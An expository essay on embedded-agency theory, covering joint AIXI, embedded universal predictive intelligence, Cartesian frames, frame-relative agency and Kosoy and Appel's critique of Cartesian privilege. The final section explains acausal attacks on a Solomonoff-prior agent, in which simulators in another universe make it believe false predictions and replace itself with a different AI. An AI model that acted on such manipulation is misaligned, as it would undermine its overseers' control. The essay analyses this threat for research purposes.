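An agent that reasons by logic can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the results of its actions. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so yields more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the sentence "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0" would make that sentence true. A long enough search would find the proof, and the program would take the $5, making the first half true. The second half would also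 be true, because in standard logic any statement of the form "if I take the $10, then ..." is true when the program does not take the $10.

The program can reproduce this argument too. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a sentence would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

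A little uncertainty prevents the division by zero, but it doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because damaged agents generally do badly, it expects going right to turn out badly, so it keeps going left. AIXI avoids these difficulties because its actions are free inputs to the environment. The privilege of boundary makes choice easy to define, and a theory without that privilege needs another definition.

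Alexei and Emmy also differ in size. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, but Emmy is a small part of her world and cannot store an exact model of it. The true universe is therefore not among her hypotheses, so Solomonoff's bound on the total error, which requires the true process to be one of the hypotheses, does not apply to her. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that the problem is not only a shortage of computing power. AIXI may be a good guide to agents whose hypotheses are approximately right, but embedded agents also have to solve problems that AIXI does not face.

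### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is the variant that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's *M* to its actions and percepts together, as one string

$$a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 a_3 e_3 \dots$$

where each percept $e_t$ consists of an observation and a reward. When it plans, joint AIXI uses the probability of $e_t$ given everything before it, including the action $a_t$. The agent's own action therefore counts as evidence about the world, and programs that predicted the action gain weight.

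Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it uses as hypotheses, so it is not one of them. Because its actions may not resemble the output of any hypothesis, Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on their simplest world, where the reward copies the agent's last action, a pattern a person would notice after a few steps. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards up to step *t* tends to zero as *t* grows. With ordinary AIXI's model, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is a short program that copies the action and so always predicts the reward correctly.

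Joint AIXI's individual predictions need not be bad. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that, infinitely often, the probability of the correct bit is below some fixed level less than 1. If a model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 a hundred times, the product of those probabilities is already about 0.00003.

Rescaling *M*'s probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 changes the result. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs never print another symbol. If *M* gives 0.45 to a 1 and 0.05 to a 0, dividing both by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, the probability of the correct next percept tends to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. They leave open what happens when the environment involves chance.

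The failure may also never occur in practice, because the harmful sequences of actions are not computable and joint AIXI might never choose one. The theorem shows that the model can fail to learn when an adversary picks the actions, but it is unknown whether joint AIXI would behave well if it picked its own.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes up the problem that joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. In this framework each hypothesis is a "universe" *λ*, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent averages over many universes, each with a weight *w(λ)*, and *ρ* is the resulting mixture. When the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, the weights change to

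$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

and it uses the new weights to predict the next percept.

Suppose the agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the agent believes only two universes are possible, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and considers them equally likely, then its own cooperation makes it certain that the copy will cooperate too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If it instead treats the copy's choice as an independent coin flip, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 2.

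*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an embedded agent with an optimal plan is equivalent to an ordinary Cartesian one if the prior weight of every universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment. A simplicity prior over universes never has this form, because it gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents. Their descriptions are shorter, since two copies of an agent need only one copy of its code.

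The main theorem about learning requires a "grain of truth", meaning that *ρ* assigns every history at least some fixed fraction of its probability in the true universe. The agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. When several such agents interact, they also approach an equilibrium in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what it observes.

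The framework requires *ρ* to give every possible history some probability. This avoids Emmy's division by zero, because expectations are defined even for actions that the agent never takes. But those expectations can still be wrong or unreasonable, as with the agent that always goes left.

A grain of truth is hard to provide because adding an agent to its own list of hypotheses changes its predictions and its best policy, and the resulting agent may not be on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A program can query the oracle about whether *ρ* gives the next bit a probability greater than *p*. This definition is circular because *ρ* is itself an average over programs that can query the oracle, but Meulemans and his co-authors prove that a consistent oracle exists.

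All the agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead before relying on its predictions of itself. The older reflective oracle avoids both limits, but it can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.

Unlike Soares's time-limited predictor, these agents have their own world among their hypotheses. But they use unlimited computation and an oracle to achieve this, so they don't model Emmy, whose difficulty is that she is smaller than her world. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, but they consider unlimited computation its main limitation.

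### The agent's own channel

An agent that predicts its own actions still describes the world from its own input channel, as joint AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* allows a universe to contain many agents but describes its history from the position of one, the "ego-agent". To count as a hypothesis, a program for the robot's universe must still print the robot's motor commands and camera images, so the privilege of vocabulary remains.

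The physics inside such a program improves. In the toy world of a million cells, the bridge rule is no shorter, but it now reads the action's cell instead of overwriting it, so the law can hold in every cell at every step.

The privilege of boundary is weaker than in AIXI. A universe can include an engineer who alters the robot's processor, and the alteration will appear as a change in the robot's actions. However, an agent that computes the best possible policy ignores its predictions of its own actions and plans as if it will always be free to follow that policy. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead uses those predictions for everything after that, so it could take a coming alteration into account. Both kinds of agent still have fixed places in the history for actions and percepts. They also assume there is a history, so the privilege of existence remains too.

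Meulemans and his co-authors point out that one can always build a Cartesian agent that behaves exactly like an optimal embedded one, by making *ρ*'s predictions of the next percept its only environment. They think this hides an important difference, because the Cartesian agent is certain of its environment while the embedded agent is unsure which universe it is in. That uncertainty would affect an agent that explores by picking a hypothesis at random and acting on it. But it does not give the embedded agent a different viewpoint, since a single rule still gives the probability of its next percept from its past actions and observations.

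## Treating the boundary between agent and world as a choice, from 2020

Even when an agent predicts its own actions, someone has to decide in advance which events count as its actions and which as its observations. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, starts instead from a set of possible worlds and treats the division into agent and environment as one of many possible divisions. The framework addresses Demski and Garrabrant's objection that the standard models separate an agent from the world it is part of.

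### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* has three parts: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives a world for each pair:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

If the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. An option can be a single movement or a whole plan for a year or a lifetime. The table has no clock, input channel or probabilities.

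Garrabrant's main example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The four worlds differ in whether the person has the umbrella (*u*) or not (*n*) and in whether there is rain (*r*) or sun (*s*).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | *ur* | *us* |
| Leave it | *nr* | *ns* |

An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. An agent that can do both controls the fact. This person controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains.

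### How rain becomes observable

Garrabrant defines observation as the ability to make one's choice depend on something. Let *S* be a set of worlds, such as the worlds with rain. The agent can observe *S* if, for every two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option *a* that copies $a_0$ when *S* is true and $a_1$ when it is false. Formally, for every state *e* of the environment,

$$a\cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a\cdot e = a_0\cdot e, \qquad a\cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a\cdot e = a_1\cdot e$$

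The person in the table cannot observe rain. If $a_0$ is "take it" and $a_1$ is "leave it", the definition requires a row with *ur* under rain and *ns* under sun, but the table has no such row. We now add two options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | *ur* | *us* |
| Leave it | *nr* | *ns* |
| Take it only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
| Take it only if it is dry | *nr* | *us* |

Each row now combines one choice for rain with one for sun, and the table has all four combinations. For any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun, so rain is observable.

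Both tables have the same worlds and weather, and neither contains a window, a forecast or a signal from the environment. Garrabrant starts with the policies and derives from them what the agent can observe, whereas AIXI's policies are functions of given observations. But whoever writes the table still has to choose its rows, and adding "take it only if it rains" means assuming that the person has some way to find out about the weather, so the framework can't be used to find out what a real person is able to see.

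The table also doesn't show which options are basic. Someone could start with "take it" and "leave it", which seems natural, and build the other two from them as policies. They could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite", and build "take it" from those. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first essay in Garrabrant's series on the framework, favours neither reading.

One consequence is that, as long as the environment has at least one possible state, an agent can't observe anything it controls. To observe whether they have the umbrella, the person would need an option that copies "leave it" if they have the umbrella and "take it" if they don't. Under that option, they would have the umbrella exactly when they didn't have it, so no such option can exist.

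Garrabrant derives the order of events in a similar way. In an example from *Category-theory-first approaches*, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. Yosef has eight options, because he has two choices of first digit and, for each, four ways to make his last digit depend on Zoe's. He cannot observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because that would require his first digit to depend on it too. Moving his first digit into the environment gives the environment four states, one for each pair of opening digits, and gives Yosef sixteen rules for choosing the last digit. He can now observe Zoe's digit but no longer controls the first one. In general, as more of the past moves into the environment, the agent controls less and observes more.

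### Different frames over the same worlds

The four umbrella worlds can also form a single row or a single column:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} ur & us & nr & ns \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} ur \\ us \\ nr \\ ns \end{pmatrix}$$

*B* is the frame of a bystander with only one option, so the environment determines everything. *P* is the frame of an agent that chooses both the umbrella and the weather. The bystander controls nothing but, by the definition, observes everything, because it has no two different options to combine. The all-powerful agent can't observe any fact that could be either true or false, because it controls all of them. This meaning of "observe" is clearly quite different from the ordinary one.

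Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives the weather's frame, in which the options are rain and sun and the person is the environment. The standard exchange of signals has the same symmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. So the privilege in AIXI comes from giving one side a reward to maximize and a prior over the other, not from the exchange alone.

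To compare two frames $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$, Garrabrant uses a pair of functions called a morphism. One function, *g*, sends each option in *A* to an option in *B*. The other, *h*, runs backwards and sends each state in *F* to a state in *E*. They must satisfy

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every option *a* in *A* and every state *f* in *F*. If such a pair exists, the agent of *D* is at least as strong as the agent of *C*, since it has a counterpart for everything *C*'s agent can do. There is a morphism from the first umbrella table to the second, which matches the rows and columns with the same names. There is none in the other direction, because "take it only if it rains" has no counterpart in the smaller table. All four of the person's possible positions form a chain, from the bystander through the person who cannot observe the weather and the person who can,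 up to the all-powerful agent.

The table with the weather as the agent does not fit between the two umbrella tables in this chain. Only the weather can guarantee rain, and only the person can guarantee having an umbrella, so neither is at least as strong as the other. The comparison therefore does not rank all frames, let alone pick out a best one.

One frame can also be part of another. This happens when an agent gives up some of its options. The person who cannot observe the weather, for example, has the same options as someone who can but has promised to ignore it. It also happens when the boundary moves. Suppose a robot has two wheels, each of which can turn or stop, so that the robot has four options. If the right wheel's motor counts as part of the environment instead, the agent has two options and the environment has twice as many states, but each combination leads to the same world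 as before. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, prove that one agent is a subagent of another exactly when the larger agent can become the smaller by giving up some options and then moving some of the remaining choice into the environment.

### What selects a frame

The theory describes what an agent could do, and leaves utilities, probabilities and the agent's actual behaviour for later work. It does not select a frame. This removes the privilege of boundary, because the robot's motor can be treated as part of the agent or part of the world, and the theory can relate the two descriptions. But anyone who wants to make a decision still has to choose a frame.

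The framework's basic assumption is also that the agent can freely choose any row. Emmy was certain she would not take the $10 bill, but whoever writes the table can still include a row for taking it. The table gives that row a definite outcome, but the theory does not explain where the outcome comes from if Emmy is a physical process that was always going to take the $5.

The privilege of existence is weaker than in most earlier models. Garrabrant adds a third column to the larger umbrella table. In this column a meteor strikes before the person is born, so every row leads to the same world *m*. The person now controls nothing, because no option guarantees an umbrella in every column, but they can still ensure that they have an umbrella if there is no meteor. By the formal definition they can also observe the meteor, since all their options agree in the one world where they don't exist.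 A frame can therefore include worlds without its agent, but it has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to measure how strongly the agent's existence supports one cosmology over another. Without probabilities it also has no simplicity prior, so the problem of measuring simplicity in an observer's vocabulary does not arise.

Sorting atoms into those inside the agent and those outside would at best select a frame for agents with clear physical edges, and someone would still have to say which atoms made up the agent. *Boundaries vs Frames* starts from a world made of atomic objects, each with its own possible states. A boundary divides up these objects, whereas a frame divides up the possible histories. A reply to it objects to reserving the word "boundary" for objects, because social boundaries are often hard to express by sorting particles. A company's boundary, for instance, depends on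 contracts at least as much as on where its employees' atoms are.

### The set of worlds

Every frame requires a set *W* of "worlds", which can have one agent's tastes built into it instead of being a neutral list of physical possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three snacks, an apple, an orange and chocolate. They replace each snack with a number for how much one agent enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. Four states of the environment then reduce to two, since the agent doesn't care which fruit is available. The simpler table is adequate for this agent, but it could not represent a second agent who loves oranges and hates apples.

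Even when the worlds are physical, what an agent can observe depends on how much detail they record. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* describes an AI that receives a number and says whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which heats it up, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also give either answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and give either answer while hot. The AI can observe whether the number is prime if the worlds record only the number and the answer, but not if they also record temperature. The definition would then require an option that copies "stay cool and say prime" for primes and "stay cool and say not prime" for other numbers, and the AI can't answer correctly in both cases without heating up.

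Adding a true detail to the description therefore removes an observation, although the machine is the same. Most ordinary acts of observation would no longer count as observations if a defender took the most detailed physical description as the correct one, because getting information nearly always changes something inside the observer. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) offers a framework that can represent levels either as ways of describing the world or as features of the world itself. Garrabrant's mathematics works equally well on either view, so it does not establish which is right.

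In *Category-theory-first approaches*, Garrabrant mentions that the framework also fits badly with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The framework assumes a complete set of possible worlds, including those that are never realised. Garrabrant calls extending it to logical uncertainty a major open problem. Someone who does not know whether a large number is prime can imagine both answers, but only one is logically possible. A viewpoint-free list of possible worlds would leave out the impossible answer, whereas the list this person needs depends on what they have managed to prove.

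### Agency relative to a frame

A Cartesian frame can model the weather as an agent as easily as it can model a person as one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. Their frames contain more than Garrabrant's. Each includes a boundary, a way to decide what causes the system's actions, a test for meaningful goals, and a standard for what counts as adapting. These match four properties of agency that they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009).

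An agent must be an individual with a boundary. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of what they are exploring. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program that uses a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The program's optimal policy can differ between the two. This is the best supported of the four cases, although one could reply that the two boundaries define two different systems.

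An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in causal models, and its result depends on which variables the model includes. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the line between the variables a model explains and those it takes as given is similarly specific to each agent. Some of this dependence may be a fault of the method, though. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives two versions of essentially the same model of a mouse, one with extra variables that set how the ordinary ones behave. Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the version with the extra variables. The paper avoids this discrepancy by using a definition that doesn't need the extra variables,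 but someone must still choose the ordinary ones.

The third property is having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so we can never determine a system's goal from its behaviour alone. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as a preference for simple goals, or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to ask whether explaining the system by its goals is useful.

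*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that if an observer can ascribe agency wherever they find a preferred state, the concept no longer separates a system's own norms from functions that a user imposes on it. Its alternative test is whether the system itself regenerates the organisation that its continued existence depends on. A bacterium would plausibly pass and a thermostat would fail. Abel and colleagues could reply that the test is one more commitment in a reference frame. That is true, but the commitment is hardly arbitrary if the test tracks a real difference between bacteria and thermostats.

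The last property is adapting to inputs. A fixed policy might turn left at a red light and right at a green one. It adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing the rule itself. This seems to show that "adapt" has two meanings rather than reveal something about the policy, and whether the policy adapts has a definite answer once the meaning is specified.

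### Whether any frame is privileged

The argument gives much stronger support to the claim that a frame must be stated than to the claim that no frame is privileged. Its conclusions about causes and adapting are that, for some or many systems, two plausible frames lead to different verdicts, but one of the two could still be better. Speed is also relative to something, but physicists have a separate reason for denying that any state of uniform motion is special, which is that the laws of physics take the same form in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no corresponding principle for agency. They call the choice of frame arbitrary but leave open which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and a defensible principle would make some frames better than others.

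The argument also has a gap. Abel and colleagues require an agent to have all the properties, so a system that lacks one of them in every frame is never an agent, however much the others vary. The gap is easier to close for a system that counts as an agent in some frame, since it will stop counting as one if the standard for any one property is strict enough. But this relies on allowing very strict standards, and they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof that would settle which standards to allow.

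*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives an example of the modest reading. It defines an agent relative to a list of stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues against leaving agency to an outside interpreter, because such an interpretation does not model how an action starts. It proposes that agents have laws of their own, which appear at a coarse-grained level of description. But the temperature of the prime-testing AI shows how much can depend on the level of description, so this proposal also needs a reason to prefer one level over another.

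Abel and colleagues discuss Dennett's principle for selecting a frame, which they suggest could mean choosing the one with the most predictive or explanatory power. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in a thermostat would gain no predictive power by treating it as an agent, but a person with a few seconds to guess what it will do next might gain a lot. On this principle, the best frame depends on what the predictor knows and can compute, so selecting it requires an observer.

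## The case against a privileged viewpoint, 2021

Garrabrant's frames contain no probabilities, so they don't address what an agent comes to believe when all its hypotheses concern its own actions and observations. In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel argued that such an agent will take seriously some ideas that no scientist would. They made this argument while introducing their own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the world without taking any agent's viewpoint. Kosoy explained the argument more plainly in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

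The problem's name comes from this work. Kosoy and Appel complained that Cartesian reasoning privileges the observer, and in 2023 Kosoy listed "Cartesian privilege" among the main open problems in the theory of agents. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shortens the name to "the problem of privilege" and describes solving it as the main reason for developing the theory.

Kosoy and Appel object that bridge rules make the true hypothesis long, and that the agent expects strange consequences from events that merely look simple to it. They also object that the agent can't treat its own existence as evidence, and that an agent in a purely hypothetical universe could manipulate it.

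### The length of the true hypothesis

A theory about particles or fields needs a bridge rule to translate its claims into predictions of what a person will see when they turn their head two degrees to the right. Kosoy tells Filan that this translation is "something monstrous".

The usual argument for a simplicity prior is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. It has worked well for theories about particles. But if every true hypothesis becomes long when rewritten in terms of pixels, it is not obvious why a preference for short programs about pixels should lead to the truth. Kosoy thinks this alone should make us suspect that something has gone wrong.

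Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rule to be longer than the laws of physics, though they concede that it would be short compared with a full description of the state of the universe. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits for the observer's address doesn't contradict them, because it leaves out the part of the rule that turns matter into perceptions. Neither side has measured a real bridge rule.

They also point out that the agent has no prior reason to think it is a robot. A rule that reads images from a random clump of dust in outer space is about as long as one that reads them from a robot's camera, so before it has any data, the agent finds the two about equally plausible. Data would soon rule out nearly all the clumps, since most would produce noise, but an agent that knew it was a running program could dismiss them without any data.

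Bridge rules of equal length cancel out when the agent compares hypotheses, so their length matters mainly if it makes learning slow or if some false hypothesis works with a much shorter rule.

### What happens when the camera goes black

Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera, so that every pixel goes black. Kosoy imagines an AI that considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant changes. This constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, so a large change would affect every atom in the universe. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because nothing in physics makes this camera special.

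Suppose, for illustration, that the laws and the starting state take *L* bits and the bridge rule takes 1,000. Suppose also that, given a way to read the pixels, "all pixels black" takes 20 bits and "the constant doubles" takes 30. The exception then adds a different number of bits to a Cartesian hypothesis than to a physical one.

| | Cartesian hypothesis | Physical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Length without the exception | *L* + 1,000 | *L* |
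| Finding the camera and reading its pixels | already included | 1,000 |
| "All pixels black" | 20 | 20 |
| "The constant doubles" | 30 | 30 |
| Total cost of the exception | 50 | 1,050 |

The strange hypothesis is *L* + 1,050 bits long in both columns, but the ordinary hypothesis is 1,000 bits longer in the Cartesian column because it needs the bridge rule to predict pixels. The exception can then use the same rule without adding further bits. The odds against the exception are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) to one in the Cartesian column and $2^{1050}$ (about $10^{316}$) to one in the physical column.

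The normal and strange hypotheses make identical predictions until every pixel is black, so no earlier data can change the odds between them. A year of video at 30 images a second contains nearly a billion images, but after all of them the odds would still be $2^{50}$ to one. Watching someone cover a hundred other robots' cameras would not change the odds either, since the strange hypothesis concerns only this robot's pixels.

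The first towel refutes the strange hypothesis if the constant stays the same. But the constant might double the second time the pixels go black, or after a full minute of darkness, and these versions are only a few bits longer.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the credence a Cartesian agent gives to such beliefs unreasonably high. With these numbers, the credence is still tiny, and the robot would not expect the constant to double. The agent's uncertainty about what follows a black image is larger, though, because the constant could also halve, gravity could reverse, or anything else could happen. All these hypotheses share the 20-bit trigger. If their consequences are written in a code where no description is the beginning of another, the weights of the consequences add up to at most 1. The total weight of all exceptions with this trigger is then at most $2^{-20}$ times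 that of ordinary physics, or about one in a million.

Whether a one-in-a-million chance matters depends on the stakes. AIXI multiplies probabilities by rewards, so it would guard its lens if it thought a black image might lose it more than a million times the reward it would give up by guarding. For a physical hypothesis, the corresponding figure is $2^{1020}$, and it is hard to think of stakes large enough to matter at those odds.

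The trigger's length also depends on the programming language. In a language where "all pixels black" takes 5 bits, the limit is one in 32, which is alarming. Nobody knows the right figure, so the example doesn't show how worried a real Cartesian agent would be about towels. But the gap between the columns is 1,000 bits however long the trigger and its consequence are.

Physical hypotheses can also have exceptions that take few bits to describe. Specifying that a constant changes above a certain temperature adds only a few bits and requires no mention of a camera. Every simplicity prior leaves some room for surprises, but in a physical vocabulary, the simple ones depend on quantities like temperature, which are the sort of thing physicists would check.

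### Whether a learner soon makes up the difference

One could reply that a bridge rule adds only a fixed amount to Solomonoff's bound on the robot's total error. The bound grows by about 0.69 for each bit in the true hypothesis, so a rule of 1,000 bits adds about 693. A random guess at one bit counts as half an error, so the robot would accumulate the same amount by guessing about 1,400 bits. A single black-and-white image of 40 by 40 pixels contains more than that. If the bridge rule adds no more error than guessing the pixels of one small image, it seems odd to build a new theory of agents to avoid it.

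Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learning can take much longer than the bound suggests, and that a few errors may be enough to cause a disaster.

The first answer relies on a game in which the agent has to enter an *n*-digit password. It gets a reward if the password is right, and otherwise it can try again. With binary digits there are $2^n$ passwords, and each failure eliminates only one. Finding the password therefore takes on the order of $2^n$ attempts, even though describing it takes only about *n* bits.

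A 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possibilities, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. Adding ten bits raises the average to about 500 million attempts but raises Solomonoff's bound only from about 14 to about 21.

The bound still holds, because the agent's predictions are excellent. On its first attempt at the 20-bit password, it gives failure a probability of 1,048,575/1,048,576, and the attempt usually does fail. If the right password is the last one it tries, its errors over the million attempts add up to about 13.4. The agent gets no reward until the end even though it predicts almost perfectly, so a bound on its prediction errors doesn't guarantee reward.

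The example shows that extra bits can drastically slow learning for an agent that has to act. It is less clear that the bits in a bridge rule have this effect. A wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas a robot can learn about its camera gradually, by noticing that neighbouring pixels tend to match or that the picture shifts when its head turns. The rule for its actions could be more like a password if nothing happened until the robot sent exactly the right sequence of currents to its motors, but most motors respond to partly right signals. Guessing the password to a real door would take any agent about $2^n$ attempts, whatever vocabulary its hypotheses used. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their own agents learn faster.

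Practical learners also have limited computing power. Solomonoff's method tests all programs at once, but a real machine generally has to run more candidates to find a longer true hypothesis. This supports Kosoy and Appel's point without relying on the artificial password, although the size of the effect depends on the learning algorithm.

Their answer about rare errors is stronger. Solomonoff's bound adds up errors regardless of how serious they are. Predicting one pixel wrongly counts the same as wrongly predicting that a bridge will hold the robot's weight, and a bound of 693 allows hundreds of mistakes of the second kind. Once the agent has discarded the obviously bad hypotheses, the rest may agree about nearly everything, so the observation that distinguishes them could come too late to prevent a serious mistake.

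A cautious learner could keep several hypotheses and decline to predict when they disagree, which is roughly the idea of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. But the true hypothesis would have to be among them. If it is 500 bits longer than a misleading rival, the learner must keep hypotheses that are $2^{500}$ times less probable than the rival. With that many hypotheses, almost anything the agent might do would be bad according to at least one of them.

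The bound also covers only the observations that the agent receives. As Kosoy and Filan discuss, an agent that chooses its actions can never refute a false prediction about an action it doesn't take. A robot that guards its lens because it wrongly predicts that a black image could cause harm will never see a black image, and so will never find out that it was wrong. A fixed amount of prediction error would be enough to correct the robot, but guarding the lens prevents that error from occurring.

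### The agent's existence as evidence

People often support a theory by pointing out that it explains why we are here. Kosoy's examples are evolution and cosmology. Once we accept evolution partly for this reason, we can use it for other purposes, such as predicting that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy says that questions about what happened before a Cartesian agent existed, or what led to its existence, are undefined for that agent.

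That seems too strong. One of AIXI's programs could simulate the Big Bang, the formation of the Earth and the evolution of the engineers who built the robot before outputting any camera images. The robot could find evidence for this program by looking at fossils, or at bacteria in a dish. It can therefore learn about evolution, and even about its own construction, much as people learn about events before they were born.

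The robot can't use its own existence as evidence. Suppose two cosmologies both leave a good deal to chance, but someone builds the robot in nine out of ten universes under the first and in one out of ten million under the second. If the cosmologies were equally probable to begin with, an ordinary application of Bayes's rule to the robot's existence would favour the first by nine million to one.

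A Cartesian agent has to turn both cosmologies into programs that output its images. A program for the second cosmology can generate universes at random until one contains the robot, and then read that robot's camera. The instruction to keep trying is short, and the bridge rule already specifies what to look for. The ten million failures neither lengthen the program nor lower the probabilities it gives to the images. So the second cosmology can avoid nearly all the penalty, however unlikely it makes the robot.

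*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states the complaint more carefully than Kosoy did in the interview. It says it is unclear how a Cartesian agent could favour one hypothesis over another because it predicts the agent's existence more strongly. The example of the fossils does not refute that objection. But the objection assumes that existence should count as evidence in the ordinary way, and the disputes over UDASSA and Sleeping Beauty show that people disagree about how much an observer can infer from existing.

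### Acausal attack

The strangest complaint is that Cartesian agents are vulnerable to acausal attack, in which a hypothetical agent tries to influence a real one by making it believe it lives in a simulation run by the hypothetical agent. The attack is "acausal" because no signal passes between the two. It works entirely through the real agent's prior, which gives some weight to every computable universe, including those whose inhabitants want to influence ours.

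The idea goes back to a 2016 argument by Paul Christiano about the universal prior, the weighting of programs behind Solomonoff's *M*. Mark Xu set it out at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A universe with laws can have a very short description. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a cellular automaton with very simple rules and very complicated behaviour. Xu thinks it quite likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere in such a universe, and that some of them would try to influence the predictions of anyone who used the prior.

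Kosoy connected this with bridge rules. Suppose the inhabitants of another universe simulate our robot and what its camera would show. They record the images somewhere easy to describe in their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. A program that runs their universe and reads that record will output the robot's images, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses.

Let *U* be our universe and *B* the bridge rule to the robot's camera and motors. Let *U′* be the other universe and *B′* the rule for reading and writing at the places its inhabitants have chosen. If both programs fit the data equally well, the odds in favour of the simulation are

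$$2^{\,[K(U)+K(B)]-[K(U')+K(B')]}$$

to one. For illustration, let *U* take 2,000 bits and *B* 1,000, and let *U′* take 2,300 and *B′* 600. The other universe has more complicated laws than ours, but the simulation is still 100 bits shorter overall, because its inhabitants have saved 400 bits on the bridge. Kosoy also uses a saving of 100 bits as an example. It makes the simulation $2^{100}$ times as probable as the truth, or about $10^{30}$ times.

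A program containing our universe inside another one could be shorter than a program for our universe alone, because description length counts only the instructions a program starts with, and a few instructions can produce an enormous computation. *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* explains that the other universe's inhabitants work out the complicated bridge rule. Their reasoning is a by-product of running *U′*, so it adds nothing to the program's length, whereas a program for our universe alone has to state the rule in full.

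The robot is now almost certain that it is in a simulation, although so far this has led to no wrong predictions. This becomes harmful when the simulation departs from what would happen in our world. The robot might then predict that something terrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a different AI. The prediction is false, but the robot will have been replaced before it can find out. It does not help to reply that the disadvantage is fixed. A disadvantage of 100 bits adds only about 69 to the bound on total error, but the attacker needs only one error.

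Kosoy sees this as a failure of agreement. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have different evidence. Two Cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, because each one's hypotheses concern its own observations. The robot could conclude that it is in a simulation while the engineers next to it, with the same evidence about the world, have no reason to think so. This is perhaps the clearest case of a privileged viewpoint affecting belief, because the robot's position, rather than anything it has learned, makes the simulation probable.

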